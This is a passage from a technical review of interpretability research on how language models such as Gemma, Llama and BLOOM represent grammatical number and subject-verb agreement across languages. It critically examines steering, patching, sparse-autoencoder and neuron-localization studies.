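The Spanish prompts contain more clues to number than the English ones. English "embarrassed" has one form, but *ayudó* is singular and *ayudaron* is plural, and the Spanish article changes too. The model could get *eran* right by copying the number of *ayudaron*, without working out which noun is the subject of the second verb. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how the model represents number at the end of the prompt in the two languages than of how it finds the subject.

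### One neuron with a positive and a negative side

Ferrando and Costa-jussà studied what L13H7 adds to the residual stream by applying principal component analysis to its outputs at the last token. This method finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. In both languages, that direction separated singular from plural subjects. They conclude that the head writes number along a single dimension.

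The analysis alone is modest evidence. The two prompts in each pair differ in little except number, so number was likely to account for much of the variation. We also need to know whether later parts of the model respond to this direction.

One of them is neuron 2069 in the feed-forward block of layer 13, which has the largest direct effect on the verb of any neuron in that block. The value of an MLP neuron in Gemma is the product of two numbers:

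neuron value = g(x · w_gate) × (x · w_in).

Here x is the incoming vector, and w_gate and w_in are fixed weights. The function g is close to zero for clearly negative inputs and leaves clearly positive ones almost unchanged. The first factor therefore turns the neuron on or off, while the second can be positive or negative. The neuron then multiplies a third fixed vector, w_out, by its value and adds the result to the residual stream. If the value is negative, the added vector points in the opposite direction to w_out.

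Neuron 2069's w_out raises the scores of "are" and "were" and lowers those of "is", "has" and "was". The output of L13H7 pushes the neuron's second factor up after a plural subject and down after a singular one, so the neuron is active in both cases, with opposite effects. If each unit of activation added 0.2 to the score of "are" and subtracted 0.2 from that of "is", an activation of 3 would shift the difference between them by 1.2 in favor of "are". This would multiply the odds of "are" against "is" by about 3.3. An activation of −3 would favor "is" by the same amount.

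The neuron distinguishes singular from plural in the same way for the Spanish verbs in the study. Several influential neurons in layer 16 also respond to the head's output with opposite signs for singular and plural.

### Changing Spanish verbs with an English direction

The most important experiment used the English direction on Spanish prompts. Ferrando and Costa-jussà changed the output of L13H7 at the last token:

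new output = old output ± α d,

where d is the main direction from the English prompts, with length 1, and α is the strength of the change. Adding d made the model prefer the plural verb after a singular Spanish subject. Subtracting it made the model prefer the singular verb after a plural one.

General damage to the model would be unlikely to cause both switches. The result also rules out the possibility that an English plural signal means "singular" in Spanish.

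The rest of the prediction changed little. In one example, the ten most probable next tokens included *era*, *es* and *fue* ("was", "is" and "was") before the intervention. Afterward, *son* and *eran* ("are" and "were") were in the top ten instead. The other seven tokens, among them *de* ("of") and *y* ("and"), stayed. None of these verbs was the most probable next token. *Era* ranked fourth before the intervention and *son* seventh after it. The "flip" is therefore a change in which verb form the model gives a higher probability, and the model might well continue the sentence with a word other than these verbs.

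The intervention may have been larger than any natural signal. In the shorter version of Ferrando and Costa-jussà's paper, the direction d came from 50 English examples, and α equalled the length of the head's output. If that output has length 10 and lies at −4 along d, the change moves it to +6, even if plural prompts normally lie at +4. In the fuller version, α was chosen using a separate set of examples, which does not guarantee a natural value either.

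The experiment therefore shows that the model responds to the English direction when it processes Spanish, but not that an English signal of normal strength would be enough. Swapping values between two real Spanish sentences along the English direction would show whether it is. Boguraev and colleagues have tested that kind of swap across many pairs of languages.

Comparing the English direction with one learned from Spanish would also help. If the Spanish direction worked at a much lower strength than the English one, the languages would share only part of the signal. Ferrando and Costa-jussà tested transfer only from English to Spanish, so a Spanish direction might work less well in English.

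They partly replicated the result in Gemma 2 2B, a model of about the same size from the next generation. Head L19H3 has the role of L13H7 in this model, and number is again the main direction in its output. Steering with the English direction greatly weakened the preference for the correct Spanish verb, but fully reversed it only when the subject was plural. In the larger Gemma 7B, head L22H6 seems to have the same role, but the evidence comes from patching and from the head's outputs, without a steering test.

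### Where English and Spanish part ways

The feed-forward block in layer 17, the last one, contributes notably more to the choice of verb in Spanish than in English. One of its neurons, number 1138, is active only after plural subjects, and promotes plural verbs in several languages other than English:

| Neuron | After a singular subject | After a plural subject |
|---|---|---|
| 2069, layer 13 | Negative: promotes "is", "has" and "was" | Positive: promotes "are" and "were" |
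| 1138, layer 17 | Close to zero | Negative: promotes Italian *avevano* ("had"), Spanish *poseen* ("possess") and French *ont* ("have") |

Neuron 1138 also responds to the output of head L13H7. That output keeps the neuron's gate closed when the subject is singular, but opens the gate and makes the second factor negative when the subject is plural. A component used for only some languages can therefore use the same number signal as a component used for English.

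All 13 tokens that Ferrando and Costa-jussà list for neuron 1138 come from Romance languages (Italian, Spanish, Portuguese and French), so "non-English" may be too broad a description of the neuron. The list is no evidence that it would help with a German plural verb such as *sprechen*.

The division between the two neurons is also slightly inconsistent. As mentioned earlier, the negative, singular side of neuron 2069 also promotes a few plurals, such as Spanish *continúan* and Italian *sembrano*. After a plural subject, the neuron must therefore lower the scores of these words, even though a plural verb is needed. Neuron 1138, which comes later, promotes both words after plural subjects and may compensate for this effect. One could test this by ablating neuron 1138 and checking whether the model makes more errors with *continúan* than with *son*.

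These neurons are consistent with a mechanism whose middle stage is shared across languages and whose early and late stages are partly separate. The same head writes the same kind of number signal in English and Spanish, and some later neurons then convert it into the verb forms of particular languages.

The evidence covers only the Gemma family and two related languages. The verbs were present and past forms of "be" and "have", which are very common and often irregular. A model could learn pairs such as "is" and "are", or *es* and *son*, as separate words, and might handle the ending in *hablan* ("they speak") differently. All the prompts also had the same kind of relative clause. Gidi and colleagues have since compared attention heads across 29 languages and five model families, which tests sharing much more widely but doesn't test this direction.

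### How does a sparse autoencoder find features?

Ferrando and Costa-jussà knew which prompts were singular and which were plural, and looked for a direction that varied with them. A sparse autoencoder looks for directions without such labels. It is a small network that learns to rewrite a model's activation vector x as a sum:

x = b + f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + error.

The baseline b is the same for every vector. Each v is a fixed direction of length 1, called a feature, and each f is that feature's activation, which is zero or positive. The autoencoder has many more features than the vector has coordinates, but training keeps most activations at zero for any one vector, which is why the autoencoder is called "sparse".

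In an invented example, two words might break down like this:

- French *docteurs* = b + 4.0 × plural noun + 3.1 × profession + 2.2 × French + error
- English "doctors" = b + 4.2 × plural noun + 3.0 × profession + 2.0 × English + error

The two languages would then share a feature for plural nouns, and each would also have a feature of its own. Researchers infer names such as "plural noun" from the texts on which a feature is active, because the autoencoder doesn't produce names.

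Features are often easier to interpret than neurons. Brinkmann and colleagues mention a neuron in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Changing it would affect all four. If grammatical number has its own feature, researchers can change it with less effect on everything else. However, a feature is part of the autoencoder's description of the model, and the model may not use exactly the same divisions.

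### Shared features in 23 languages

Brinkmann and colleagues trained autoencoders on the residual stream in the middle layer of two models with eight billion parameters each, Meta's Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B. Llama-3-8B's training text was over 90% English. Aya-23-8B was designed for 23 languages. Three of these languages are Germanic (English, German and Dutch), five are Romance (Spanish, Portuguese, French, Italian and Romanian) and four are Slavic (Russian, Ukrainian, Polish and Czech). The other eleven are Greek, Hindi, Persian, Hebrew, Arabic, Turkish, Japanese, Korean, Chinese, Vietnamese and Indonesian.

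The researchers took annotated sentences in these languages and kept the grammatical categories that were annotated in at least six of them. They then selected features in three steps:

1. For each category and language, they trained a probe to detect the category from the sum of the activations at all tokens in a sentence.
2. They estimated how much each autoencoder feature affected the probe's score, and kept the 32 features with the largest effects.
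3. They called a feature multilingual if it was on the lists of at least two languages.

For the second step they used attribution patching, which approximates the effect of patching each feature without running the model again for every one. It multiplies the change in a feature by the slope of the score with respect to that feature. The score here was the probe's, so a high-ranking feature is one with a large estimated effect on the probe's score.

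The overlap between languages, measured by the Jaccard index, reached 50% for some categories. For two lists of 32 features, that would be about 21 shared features. The autoencoder for Llama has about 32,800 features, so two random lists of 32 would share 0.03 on average. Overlap was higher for categories that occur in more languages, including number.

Llama and Aya had similar amounts of overlap in most categories, so a model evidently doesn't need training text balanced across languages to develop shared features. Brinkmann and colleagues suggest that a model that learns one language very thoroughly may form general categories it can reuse for others.

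Some features that languages share are used for more than one grammatical category. On average, two categories had 13.9% of their multilingual features in common, but singular number and masculine gender had 40.6%. Words such as French *il* ("he") are both singular and masculine, so a feature that responds to them would help a probe detect either category.

Part of the overlap may also come from the autoencoders, whose training text was mostly English. To test them, Brinkmann and colleagues replaced Llama's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measured how well the model still predicted text. On their scale, 100% means no loss and 0% means the same loss as setting the activations to zero. The autoencoders scored 93% on English and French but 85% on Turkish and 81% on Chinese.

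The autoencoder therefore captures less of what the model does in Turkish and Chinese. A feature that occurs only in Turkish would rarely appear in the autoencoder's training text, so the autoencoder might never learn a separate entry for it. English features, which are well represented, would dominate the Turkish list and make the languages look more alike. Training an autoencoder on equal amounts of text from all 23 languages would show how large this effect is.

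### A plural noun is not an agreeing verb

Not all of the shared features concern agreement. Brinkmann and colleagues show a feature that responds to plural nouns, with examples from English, German, Finnish and Indonesian. In one example, "The teacher helped the students", the only plural noun is the object. A feature that responds to "students" does not identify "the teacher" as the subject.

The Indonesian example contains *lelaki-lelaki* ("men"), a plural formed by repeating the noun. Indonesian verbs don't agree with their subjects in number, so the model can't be using this feature for agreement in Indonesian. It may use the feature to predict *ist* ("is") or *sind* ("are") in German, but whether it does requires a separate test.

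The probes also can't distinguish subjects from other words, because their input is the sum of all the activations in a sentence. A plural they detect could come from an object, an adjective or a pronoun. They are therefore better suited to testing whether languages represent number similarly than to testing agreement.

### From the classifier to the model's output

In the first causal test, Brinkmann and colleagues ablated all the multilingual features and measured the probes' accuracy. In Llama, accuracy dropped to an average of 61% across the categories, which is near chance. When they ablated only the top quarter of those features, ranked by how many languages they mattered for and how strong their effects were, accuracy dropped to 64%.

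This is good evidence that probes for different languages rely on some of the same features. A feature can count as "multilingual" by being important in only two related languages, so it matters that the most widely shared quarter of these features had most of the effect.

But the experiment measures the probe's accuracy. The probe works on the same layer as the autoencoder, so removing the features removes information the probe would have used. The experiment does not test what Llama's later layers would do without those features. Llama might still choose *sind* after a plural German subject by using features that rank lower for the probe.

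In the translation test, the intervention did change the model's output. Brinkmann and colleagues changed one feature for number, gender or tense while Llama translated sentences between English, French, German and Turkish. The number sentences included "The scientist discovers" and "The scientists discover". Without an intervention, Llama almost always chose the right verb in such sentences, and the researchers used only cases where it did.

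For each category, they picked the multilingual feature whose activations were easiest to interpret. Each time the model generated a new token, they set this feature at the last token to a multiple of its highest recorded value. To measure the effect, they ran the finished translation through the model without the intervention and checked whether the probe's classification had changed. Each setting had 64 examples.

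Changing a single feature often changed the grammar of the translation, although for some categories it often didn't. The probes' predictions for other categories seldom changed, so the interventions were fairly selective. Brinkmann and colleagues say that activating the same plural feature can make the model predict plural verbs in different languages.

However, the success rate for number does not measure those verbs separately. Suppose Llama is translating "The scientist discovers" into French and the plural feature produces *Les scientifiques découvrent* ("The scientists discover"). The subject has become plural too, so ordinary agreement could explain the plural verb. A stricter test would keep the subject *Le docteur* ("The doctor") fixed and measure whether the feature makes the model prefer *sont* ("are") to *est* ("is"). Ferrando and Costa-jussà ran this stricter kind of test, with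 the Spanish subject unchanged.

The feature's effect is also hard to measure in Turkish, which often allows a singular verb form with a plural subject. One of the sentence pairs has *değil* ("is not") after a singular subject and *değiller* ("are not") after a plural one. If the intervention makes the noun plural but leaves *değil* unchanged, the result may still be grammatical. Counting only plural verbs would understate the feature's effect in Turkish, while counting any plural word would overstate its effect on verbs.

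The interventions also had to be strong, often pushing features beyond their normal range. Extreme values sometimes made the model repeat one token endlessly. In a further set of natural sentences, Brinkmann and colleagues had to adjust the strength separately for each category and language. The same feature can therefore work in several languages but have different effects at the same strength.

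They also noticed that some features with a large effect on the probe had less effect on what the model generated, which they describe as a difference between "knowing" and "saying". If number follows the same pattern, the features that best reveal it in many languages may not be the ones that most affect the verb. A direct test would be to patch in features from a subject of the other number and rank them by their effect on the verb.

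### Singular against plural, or plural against nothing?

A shared number signal could take two forms. The model might have one signal for singular and another for plural, or it might mark only plural and treat a noun as singular when the plural signal is missing. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) found mostly the second form in English and calls it privative.

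They began with Pythia-70M, a small six-layer model, and trained autoencoders on its initial word vectors and on the outputs of its attention and feed-forward parts. They looked for features whose values differed clearly between prompts such as "The man in the park" and "The men in the park". They then swapped a feature's value between the two prompts and measured how far the model's preference moved towards the other verb form. They averaged this preference over 367 verb pairs, giving more weight to the likely ones, so it did not depend on "is" and "are" alone.

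In Pythia, the search found almost only features for plural nouns, although it could have found features for singular nouns just as easily. It found some singular features, but only with a set of 11-token prompts that had long relative clauses.

Solinsky and Pakhomov then examined the initial word vectors of Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Across the three models, they list 15 features of these vectors that affect the verb, and 14 of them mark plural nouns. The only singular one was in Llama. The next table gives the strongest plural feature in each model. A share of 1 would mean that the feature alone accounts for the whole difference between the singular and plural prompts:

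| Model | Words after the subject | Share when plural value becomes singular | Share when singular value becomes plural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | relative clause | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| Pythia-70M | prepositional phrase | 0.63 | 0.26 |
| Gemma 2 2B | relative clause | 0.56 | 0.26 |
| Gemma 2 2B | prepositional phrase | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | relative clause | 0.46 | 0.69 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | prepositional phrase | 0.33 | 0.67 |

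Removing the plural signal had a larger effect than adding it in Pythia and Gemma, but a smaller effect in Llama. Both swaps cover the same distance, so the two effects would be equal if the verb preference changed in proportion to the feature. The difference between them therefore reflects how later layers respond to the feature. It doesn't show how the noun's vector encodes number, so the Pythia and Gemma results aren't further evidence that singular is the default.

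The better evidence is the near absence of singular features, although the autoencoder may be partly responsible for it. Suppose singular nouns lie at −1 along a number direction and plural nouns at +1. The autoencoder could use a baseline of 0 and have one singular feature and one plural feature. It could also use a baseline of −1 and have only a plural feature, with a value of 2 for plural nouns. Both versions describe the nouns exactly, but the second needs fewer active features, and sparse training favors it if most other words also lie near −1.

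We could distinguish these cases without an autoencoder by comparing singular and plural nouns with words that have no number, such as the preposition "near". If singular nouns lie close to prepositions along the number direction and plural nouns lie farther away, the model marks only plural. If prepositions lie between the singular and plural nouns, it marks both.

The model may also change from one form to the other between the noun and the verb. In Pythia, a plural noun affected the verb mainly by suppressing a feature that promotes singular verbs by default. A feature that promotes plural verbs mattered less. In Gemma 2B, neuron 2069 is negative after a singular subject and positive after a plural one. A later layer can produce such opposite values from a plural-only signal by subtracting a constant. For example, subtracting 0.5 from signals of 0 and 1 gives −0.5 and +0.5.

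All the prompts in Solinsky and Pakhomov's study were English, so the result may depend on how English nouns mark number. Most have no ending in the singular and add "-s" in the plural. Italian has both singular and plural endings, as in *ragazzo* ("boy") and *ragazzi* ("boys"). Arabic also has a dual, a form for exactly two, so a single plural feature could not represent all its number distinctions. A model might mark only the plural in English but mark every number in Italian and Arabic.

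Two findings hint that the English result extends to other languages. Pythia's plural-verb feature also promotes Portuguese *são* and French *sont* (both "are") and Italian *hanno* ("have"), although nobody tested whether the model uses the feature when it processes sentences in those languages. In the steering experiment on Gemma 2 2B, the English direction turned Spanish plural verbs into singular ones more completely than it turned singular verbs into plural ones, and the model's English features had the same asymmetry.

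If Italian marks both singular and plural, an English plural feature would only partly work in Italian. Adding it to an Italian singular noun would leave the singular signal in place, giving the model conflicting signals. Removing it from a plural noun would leave no number signal, and the model might then choose the more common verb form. Repeating the swaps with pairs such as *ragazzo* and *ragazzi* would test whether these effects occur.

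## Does sharing depend on whether the verb is visibly inflected?

Sharing seems to depend on visible inflection, at least for attention heads. Gidi and colleagues found that the heads that affect the verb form are more alike between two languages with visible agreement, such as Spanish and Finnish, than between one of these and a language without it, such as Swedish. English is more like the inflecting languages in the third person singular, where its verbs change form. But patching detects a head only if the model's scores for the verb depend on that head, so part of the difference may come from the method.

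### Conjugation prompts in 29 languages

The main experiments used six models from five families: BLOOM-7B1, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.2 3B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2 7B. Every prompt includes a verb, and the model has to supply one of that verb's present-tense forms. The Spanish prompt for "you eat" is *Conjugación del verbo comer en presente: Tú* ("Conjugation of the verb eat in the present: you"), and the correct next word is *comes*. Changing *Tú* to *Yo* ("I") makes *como* correct instead.

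Gidi and colleagues started with 34 languages. They kept a verb only if its two forms differed in the last token alone and the model produced the right form. They kept a language in a given model only if at least 50 prompts remained. They excluded Irish, Persian, Slovenian, Ukrainian and Welsh. Of the 29 languages left, 24 have visible agreement in these prompts, four do not (Chinese, Danish, Norwegian and Swedish), and English is in between.

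### Two ways to score a head

To test a head, the researchers record its output on the *Tú* prompt and insert it into the *Yo* prompt. They then measure how far this moves the model towards its normal behavior on the *Tú* prompt. If s is the model's score (logit) for a word, the two measures are:

target-logit recovery = [s(comes) after patching − s(comes) with *Yo*] / [s(comes) with *Tú* − s(comes) with *Yo*]

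minimal-pair recovery = [d after patching − d with *Yo*] / [d with *Tú* − d with *Yo*], where d = s(comes) − s(como)

Target-logit recovery measures whether the right form gains. Minimal-pair recovery measures whether the contrast between the two forms returns. Here is an example with invented scores:

| Run | s(comes) | s(como) | Target-logit recovery | Minimal-pair recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
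| *Yo* prompt | 10 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| *Tú* prompt | 15 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| *Yo* prompt, head A patched | 12 | 11 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| *Yo* prompt, head B patched | 12 | 16 | 0.4 | 0 |
| *Yo* prompt, head C patched | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0.4 |

Heads A and B have the same target-logit recovery, but B raises the logits of both verb forms equally, so it doesn't help the model choose between them. Head C lowers the logit of *como* without changing the logit of *comes*, an effect that only minimal-pair recovery detects.

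Minimal-pair recovery needs two different verb forms. Non-inflecting languages use the same form with every subject, as Swedish does with *talar* ("speak"), so comparisons with them have to use target-logit recovery.

### How similar are the inflecting languages?

Each language gets a map with one score per head, and Gidi and colleagues correlate the maps of two languages for the same model, the same pair of subjects and the same direction of patching. With minimal-pair recovery, the average correlations between inflecting languages were:

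| Subjects | Spanish forms of "speak" | One direction | Other direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| I / you (one person) | hablo / hablas | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| I / he | hablo / habla | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| we / they | hablamos / hablan | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| he / they | habla / hablan | 0.54 | 0.56 |

The overall mean correlation is 0.59, which squares to 0.35, so one language's map typically accounts for about a third of the variation in another's. The standard deviation is 0.32, so many pairs of languages are far more or far less similar than average. A split-half test within each language would show how much of the gap between 0.59 and 1 is noise.

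Most of the comparisons in this average concern person. Only the last row of the table changes number alone in the third person, as in "the doctor" and "the doctors", and its correlations of 0.54 and 0.56 are slightly below the mean. Nouns are always in the third person ("the doctor" never takes the second-person *hablas*), so this row is also the most relevant to ordinary agreement.

With target-logit recovery, the inflecting languages were less similar and varied more. Heads like B in the example could explain this, since they help predict a particular word and so may depend on the language's vocabulary. Minimal-pair recovery excludes these heads and keeps those that separate the two endings.

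### Swedish, Chinese and English

Inflecting languages resembled one another much more than they resembled Chinese, Danish, Norwegian or Swedish. The gap appeared in every model family, although its size varied. Gidi and colleagues conclude that models reuse heads when languages require the same grammatical operation.

The low similarity may partly be noise. *Talar* is correct after both *jag* ("I") and *du* ("you"), so changing the pronoun should barely change its score, which leaves a head almost nothing to recover. Suppose the score is 14.0 after *jag* and 14.1 after *du*. A head that happens to add 0.05 then has a recovery of 0.5, even though it does nothing important. A map with many such values would correlate weakly with any other map.

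Comparisons among the non-inflecting languages support this explanation. The similarity between their maps was also fairly low, even though Danish, Norwegian and Swedish are closely related and have very similar grammar. If the maps captured how a model processes these languages, the maps for at least those three should have looked alike.

A head might also carry the subject's person to the verb in Swedish without affecting the output. The model could have learned this from Spanish and other languages, even though Swedish doesn't require it. Patching between Swedish prompts would miss such a head. To find it, researchers could take the head's output from a Swedish prompt with *du*, insert it into a Spanish prompt with *Yo*, and check whether *comes* becomes more likely relative to *como*.

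English allows a better comparison because the language stays the same while the need for agreement changes. In all six models, the English maps were more similar to those of inflecting languages when the third person singular was involved. Similarity increased most in Gemma 2 9B and BLOOM-7B1 and least in Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B.

In the table above, the inflecting languages' rows with "he" average 0.59, and so do their rows without it. This suggests that the third person singular does not generally make the maps more similar, which makes the English shift more convincing. The check isn't perfect, because these averages use minimal-pair recovery and the English result uses target-logit recovery.

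The shift could still mean that the model uses the shared heads only when English needs an ending, or that it always uses them but they affect the verb's score only when the ending depends on the subject.

### Do the shared heads do the same job?

Gidi and colleagues also measured how the 20 highest-scoring heads divide their attention at the last position of the prompt:

| Top heads | Pronoun | Infinitive | Everything else |
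|---|---|---|---|
| Inflecting languages, minimal-pair recovery | 28.8% | 2.3% | 68.9% |
| Inflecting languages, target-logit recovery | 29.1% | 2.4% | 68.5% |
| Non-inflecting languages, target-logit recovery | 17.7% | 6.1% | 76.2% |

Heads that were in the top 20 in two languages divided their attention similarly in both, with an average similarity of about 0.93. Gidi and colleagues take this as evidence that the shared heads have similar functions.

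However, 0.93 is less impressive than it sounds, because nearly any two rows of the table would score highly. "Everything else" always receives most of the attention, so even the last two rows, which they describe as a stark contrast, have a cosine similarity of 0.98 and a Pearson correlation of 0.97. Those rows are averages over many heads, which are smoother than single heads, so their scores aren't strictly comparable with 0.93. A fairer baseline would compare an important head in French with a different important head in German. If those pairs also scored about 0.9, the attention figures would be almost no evidence of a shared function.

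The sign of each head's effect would be more informative, but the maps leave it out. Repeating the correlations with signed scores would need no new experiments.

### A conjugation exercise is not a sentence

The prompts also differ from ordinary agreement in where the subject appears. When the verb form is a single token, as *comes* is, the pronoun is the last token of the prompt. The model predicts the verb from the pronoun's own position, so no head has to bring person or number there from an earlier word. After "the doctor near the cars", by contrast, attention has to carry the number of *doctor* past the attractor *cars*. The heads in this study may be doing something else, such as combining the pronoun with the request for a present-tense form.

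Training text also includes many conjugation tables, and a model may have learned to complete them in a way that it doesn't use in normal sentences. Running the conjugation prompts through Gemma 2B could test this, because Ferrando and Costa-jussà found a head in that model that writes the subject's number in English and Spanish sentences. If the same head ranked near the top on conjugation prompts, the results would be more likely to apply to sentences.

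Keeping only the cases that a model gets right could make languages look more alike than they are. The remaining verbs may be common ones with regular endings, and the model might use a different mechanism for the verbs it gets wrong. Filtering still makes sense because patching cannot restore a correct preference that the model never had.

Finally, Gidi and colleagues patched only attention heads, so they may have missed the stage at which languages differ most. In Gemma 2B, English and Spanish differed most clearly in the last feed-forward block, after the heads had supplied the grammatical number.

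### English and Chinese verbs

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Same but Different*, tested both kinds of parts, although they studied the past tense instead of agreement. English marks the past tense on the verb, while a Chinese verb has the same form after "now" and "yesterday". They gave Qwen2-0.5B-instruct prompts of the form "Now I walk. Yesterday I also", using 62 verbs in each language.

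Some heads in layer 21 copy the verb from earlier in the prompt, and the model's performance depends on them in both English and Chinese. Ablating three of them moved the correct English form down an average of 142 places in the model's next-token ranking, and Chinese verbs down 202.

Two heads in layer 19 promote past-tense words and matter mainly in English. Without them, English present-tense forms rose 83 places on average, while the correct past-tense forms hardly moved. In Chinese, the correct verb rose only about five places. These heads seem to suppress "walk" when the model should write "walked".

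But Zhang and colleagues found that the same heads also promote Chinese verbs followed by 了 (*le*), which marks a completed action, and still represent the past on Chinese prompts, so they aren't tied to English vocabulary. A head can evidently carry a grammatical signal in a language where the task doesn't require it. This makes it more plausible that a model also represents the subject's person in Swedish without using it to choose the verb form.

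English and Chinese differed most when the feed-forward blocks from layer 20 onward were ablated. With all of them ablated, the correct English form was the top prediction for 11 of the 62 verbs, down from 36. In Chinese the number fell from 16 to 15. In one English example, "visited" was no longer the top prediction, but "visit", "visits" and two Chinese words for "visit" were among the top predictions, so the model still had the right meaning but no longer picked the right form.

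If removing several blocks had only damaged the model in general, Chinese should have suffered too, so these blocks probably do help to produce English past-tense forms. But the model got only a quarter of the Chinese verbs right before the removal, so it is a poor example of how a model handles Chinese. Patching also has the same limitation as in Swedish: because the two Chinese forms are identical, Zhang and colleagues could locate the past-tense heads only with English prompts, and they might have missed a head that mattered only in Chinese.

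Their other experiment gives a rough comparison for the correlation of 0.59. BLOOM-560M had to complete short texts about two people. In one, Susan and Mary go to a bar and the last sentence begins "Susan gave a drink to", so the answer is "Mary". The researchers measured how often each head made a large contribution to the residual stream. These frequencies had a correlation of 0.72 between the English and Chinese versions of the task, and 0.48 between the English version and the English past-tense task.

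Two unrelated tasks can therefore have fairly similar maps, probably because some heads are active in almost any text. Patching with minimal pairs removes much of that common activity, so its baseline should be lower than 0.48. That baseline would be easy to measure in the agreement study by comparing the Spanish agreement map with a Spanish map for another task.

Zhang and colleagues also found that two models trained separately, one on English and one on Chinese, solved the name task in largely the same steps, although the models have no heads in common. A multilingual model could likewise develop the same procedure twice, in different heads for different languages. The correlation between maps would then be low even though the heads functioned similarly.

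### Model size and instruction tuning

Gidi and colleagues compared 12 models with between 0.5 and 9 billion parameters. Similarity between languages rose with model size in some families but hardly changed in others. Accuracy didn't explain the differences, because a model could have quite different maps for languages it handled equally well.

They also compared five models with their instruction-tuned versions, which had been further trained to follow requests. The changes in similarity were small and went in both directions. The shared heads seem to develop while a model learns to predict text and to change little during later tuning.

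### When does sharing develop?

Gidi and colleagues applied their method to eight checkpoints of BLOOM-1b7, which are copies of the model saved during training, from step 1,000 to step 300,000. Similarity between languages generally rose over training, more smoothly for target-logit recovery than for minimal-pair recovery. For some pairs of languages, similarity rose early and then levelled off, while for others it rose gradually.

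Wang, Minervini and Ponti (2024) report in *Probing the Emergence of Cross-lingual Alignment during LLM Training* that the checkpoint files for steps 1,000 and 10,000 are duplicates, as are those for steps 250,000 and 300,000. Gidi and colleagues list all four, so unless someone has since corrected the files, they tested six different models instead of eight, and the true training step of two of them is uncertain. A curve that levels off at the end might then show the same model measured twice.

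Wang and colleagues left out the duplicates and used probes to find the 50 neurons in a layer that best reveal a word's number. In BLOOM-1b7, the overlap in these neurons between languages rose steadily, but over only four checkpoints. In two smaller versions, it fell almost to zero at one checkpoint (step 600,000 in BLOOM-560M and step 400,000 in BLOOM-1b1). Those checkpoints did badly even in English, so they may be damaged or come from an unstable moment in training, which makes them poor evidence that languages stop sharing neurons.

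The smallest model had the highest overlap for most of training, partly because its layers are smaller. Chance overlap is 4.9% in its layers of 1,024 neurons and 2.4% in BLOOM-1b7's layers of 2,048.

Probing can't show whether the shared neurons affect the verb. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, came closer by following agreement features through the training of BLOOM-1b1. To compare the same feature across checkpoints, they used a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder trained on several checkpoints at once. For each language, they estimated how much zeroing each feature would reduce the model's preference for the correct verb form, then compared the languages' top ten features.

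| Training text so far | Agreement accuracy | Overlap between languages |
|---|---|---|
| 6 billion tokens | Already much improved | Moderate |
| 55 billion tokens | Close to its final level | Slightly lower for English, French, Spanish and Portuguese |
| 341 billion tokens | About the same | Clearly higher, especially for languages in Latin script |

So the model learned to choose the right verb form well before the overlap between its languages peaked. Bayazit and colleagues describe early features that respond to one language, such as a detector for the main verb in English, and later ones that respond to several. But some features were multilingual from the start. One for relative pronouns, such as English "that" and Spanish *que*, responded in five languages and was about equally important at all three checkpoints.

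The increase may not be specific to agreement. In *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, Riemenschneider and Frank (2025) found that BLOOM's neurons for meanings such as "house" and "earthquake" also became more alike across languages during training. They suggest that a model with limited capacity saves space by replacing separate representations with shared ones. Comparing agreement with an unrelated task at each checkpoint would show whether agreement converges faster.

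Hindi and Arabic shared fewer agreement features with the other languages even at the end of training, and most of the features Hindi did share were for punctuation and brackets. Both languages inflect their verbs visibly, so visible inflection alone doesn't guarantee sharing. Bayazit and colleagues point to differences in script and in the agreement rules themselves. A Hindi verb can agree with its object instead of its subject, depending on the verb's aspect. The most important Hindi features carried more information about aspect and objects than the English and French ones did.

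## Do languages with similar grammar share more agreement units?

In Gemma 3 4B, languages with similar grammar tend to share more agreement units. Kryvosheieva and colleagues compared 57 languages and found a moderate correlation between how similar two languages' grammar is and how many layer-output neurons respond to subject–verb agreement in both. They tested the effect of removing such neurons only in English, so we don't know whether the shared neurons help the model choose verbs in the other languages.

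### How did the study find agreement neurons?

The method, called functional localization, comes from brain research. Neuroscientists find the brain areas that process faces by comparing brain activity when people look at faces with activity when they look at other objects. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) applied this method to language models. They gave each model 240 sentences and 240 strings of non-words, and selected the 1% of layer-output neurons whose responses were most clearly stronger for the sentences. When they set these neurons to zero, Llama 3.1 8B continued "The quick brown fox" with "of An O of An O of". When they set the same number of randomly chosen neurons to zero, it still wrote "jumps over the lazy dog".

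Kryvosheieva and colleagues compared grammatical sentences with ungrammatical ones instead:

1. They ran the model on both sentences of each minimal pair and recorded every neuron's activation at the last token.
2. They dropped the sign, so that −4 and 4 both counted as 4.
3. For each neuron, they compared the two sets of values with a Welch t-test.
4. They kept the 1% of neurons with the highest t.

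The test computes

t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂),

where m₁ is the neuron's average size on the n₁ grammatical sentences, s₁ is the standard deviation, and m₂, s₂ and n₂ are the same for the ungrammatical ones. A high t means that the neuron is reliably more active, in either direction, when the sentence is correct. Gemma 3 4B has 34 layers of 2,560 neurons, or 87,040 in all, so each list has 870 neurons.

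This procedure can miss neurons that the model uses to choose the verb. Suppose a neuron's activation is +3 whenever the subject is singular and −3 whenever it is plural. Its absolute activation is 3 in both "the author laughs" and "the author laugh", so t is zero. Neurons that are more active on errors have a negative t and are also left out.

The last token is also an odd place to study how the model chooses a verb. In an autoregressive model, activations there can't affect the probability of any word in the sentence, because the model has already processed them all. A neuron on the list responds to whether the sentence was correct, but it may or may not have made the correct verb more likely earlier on.

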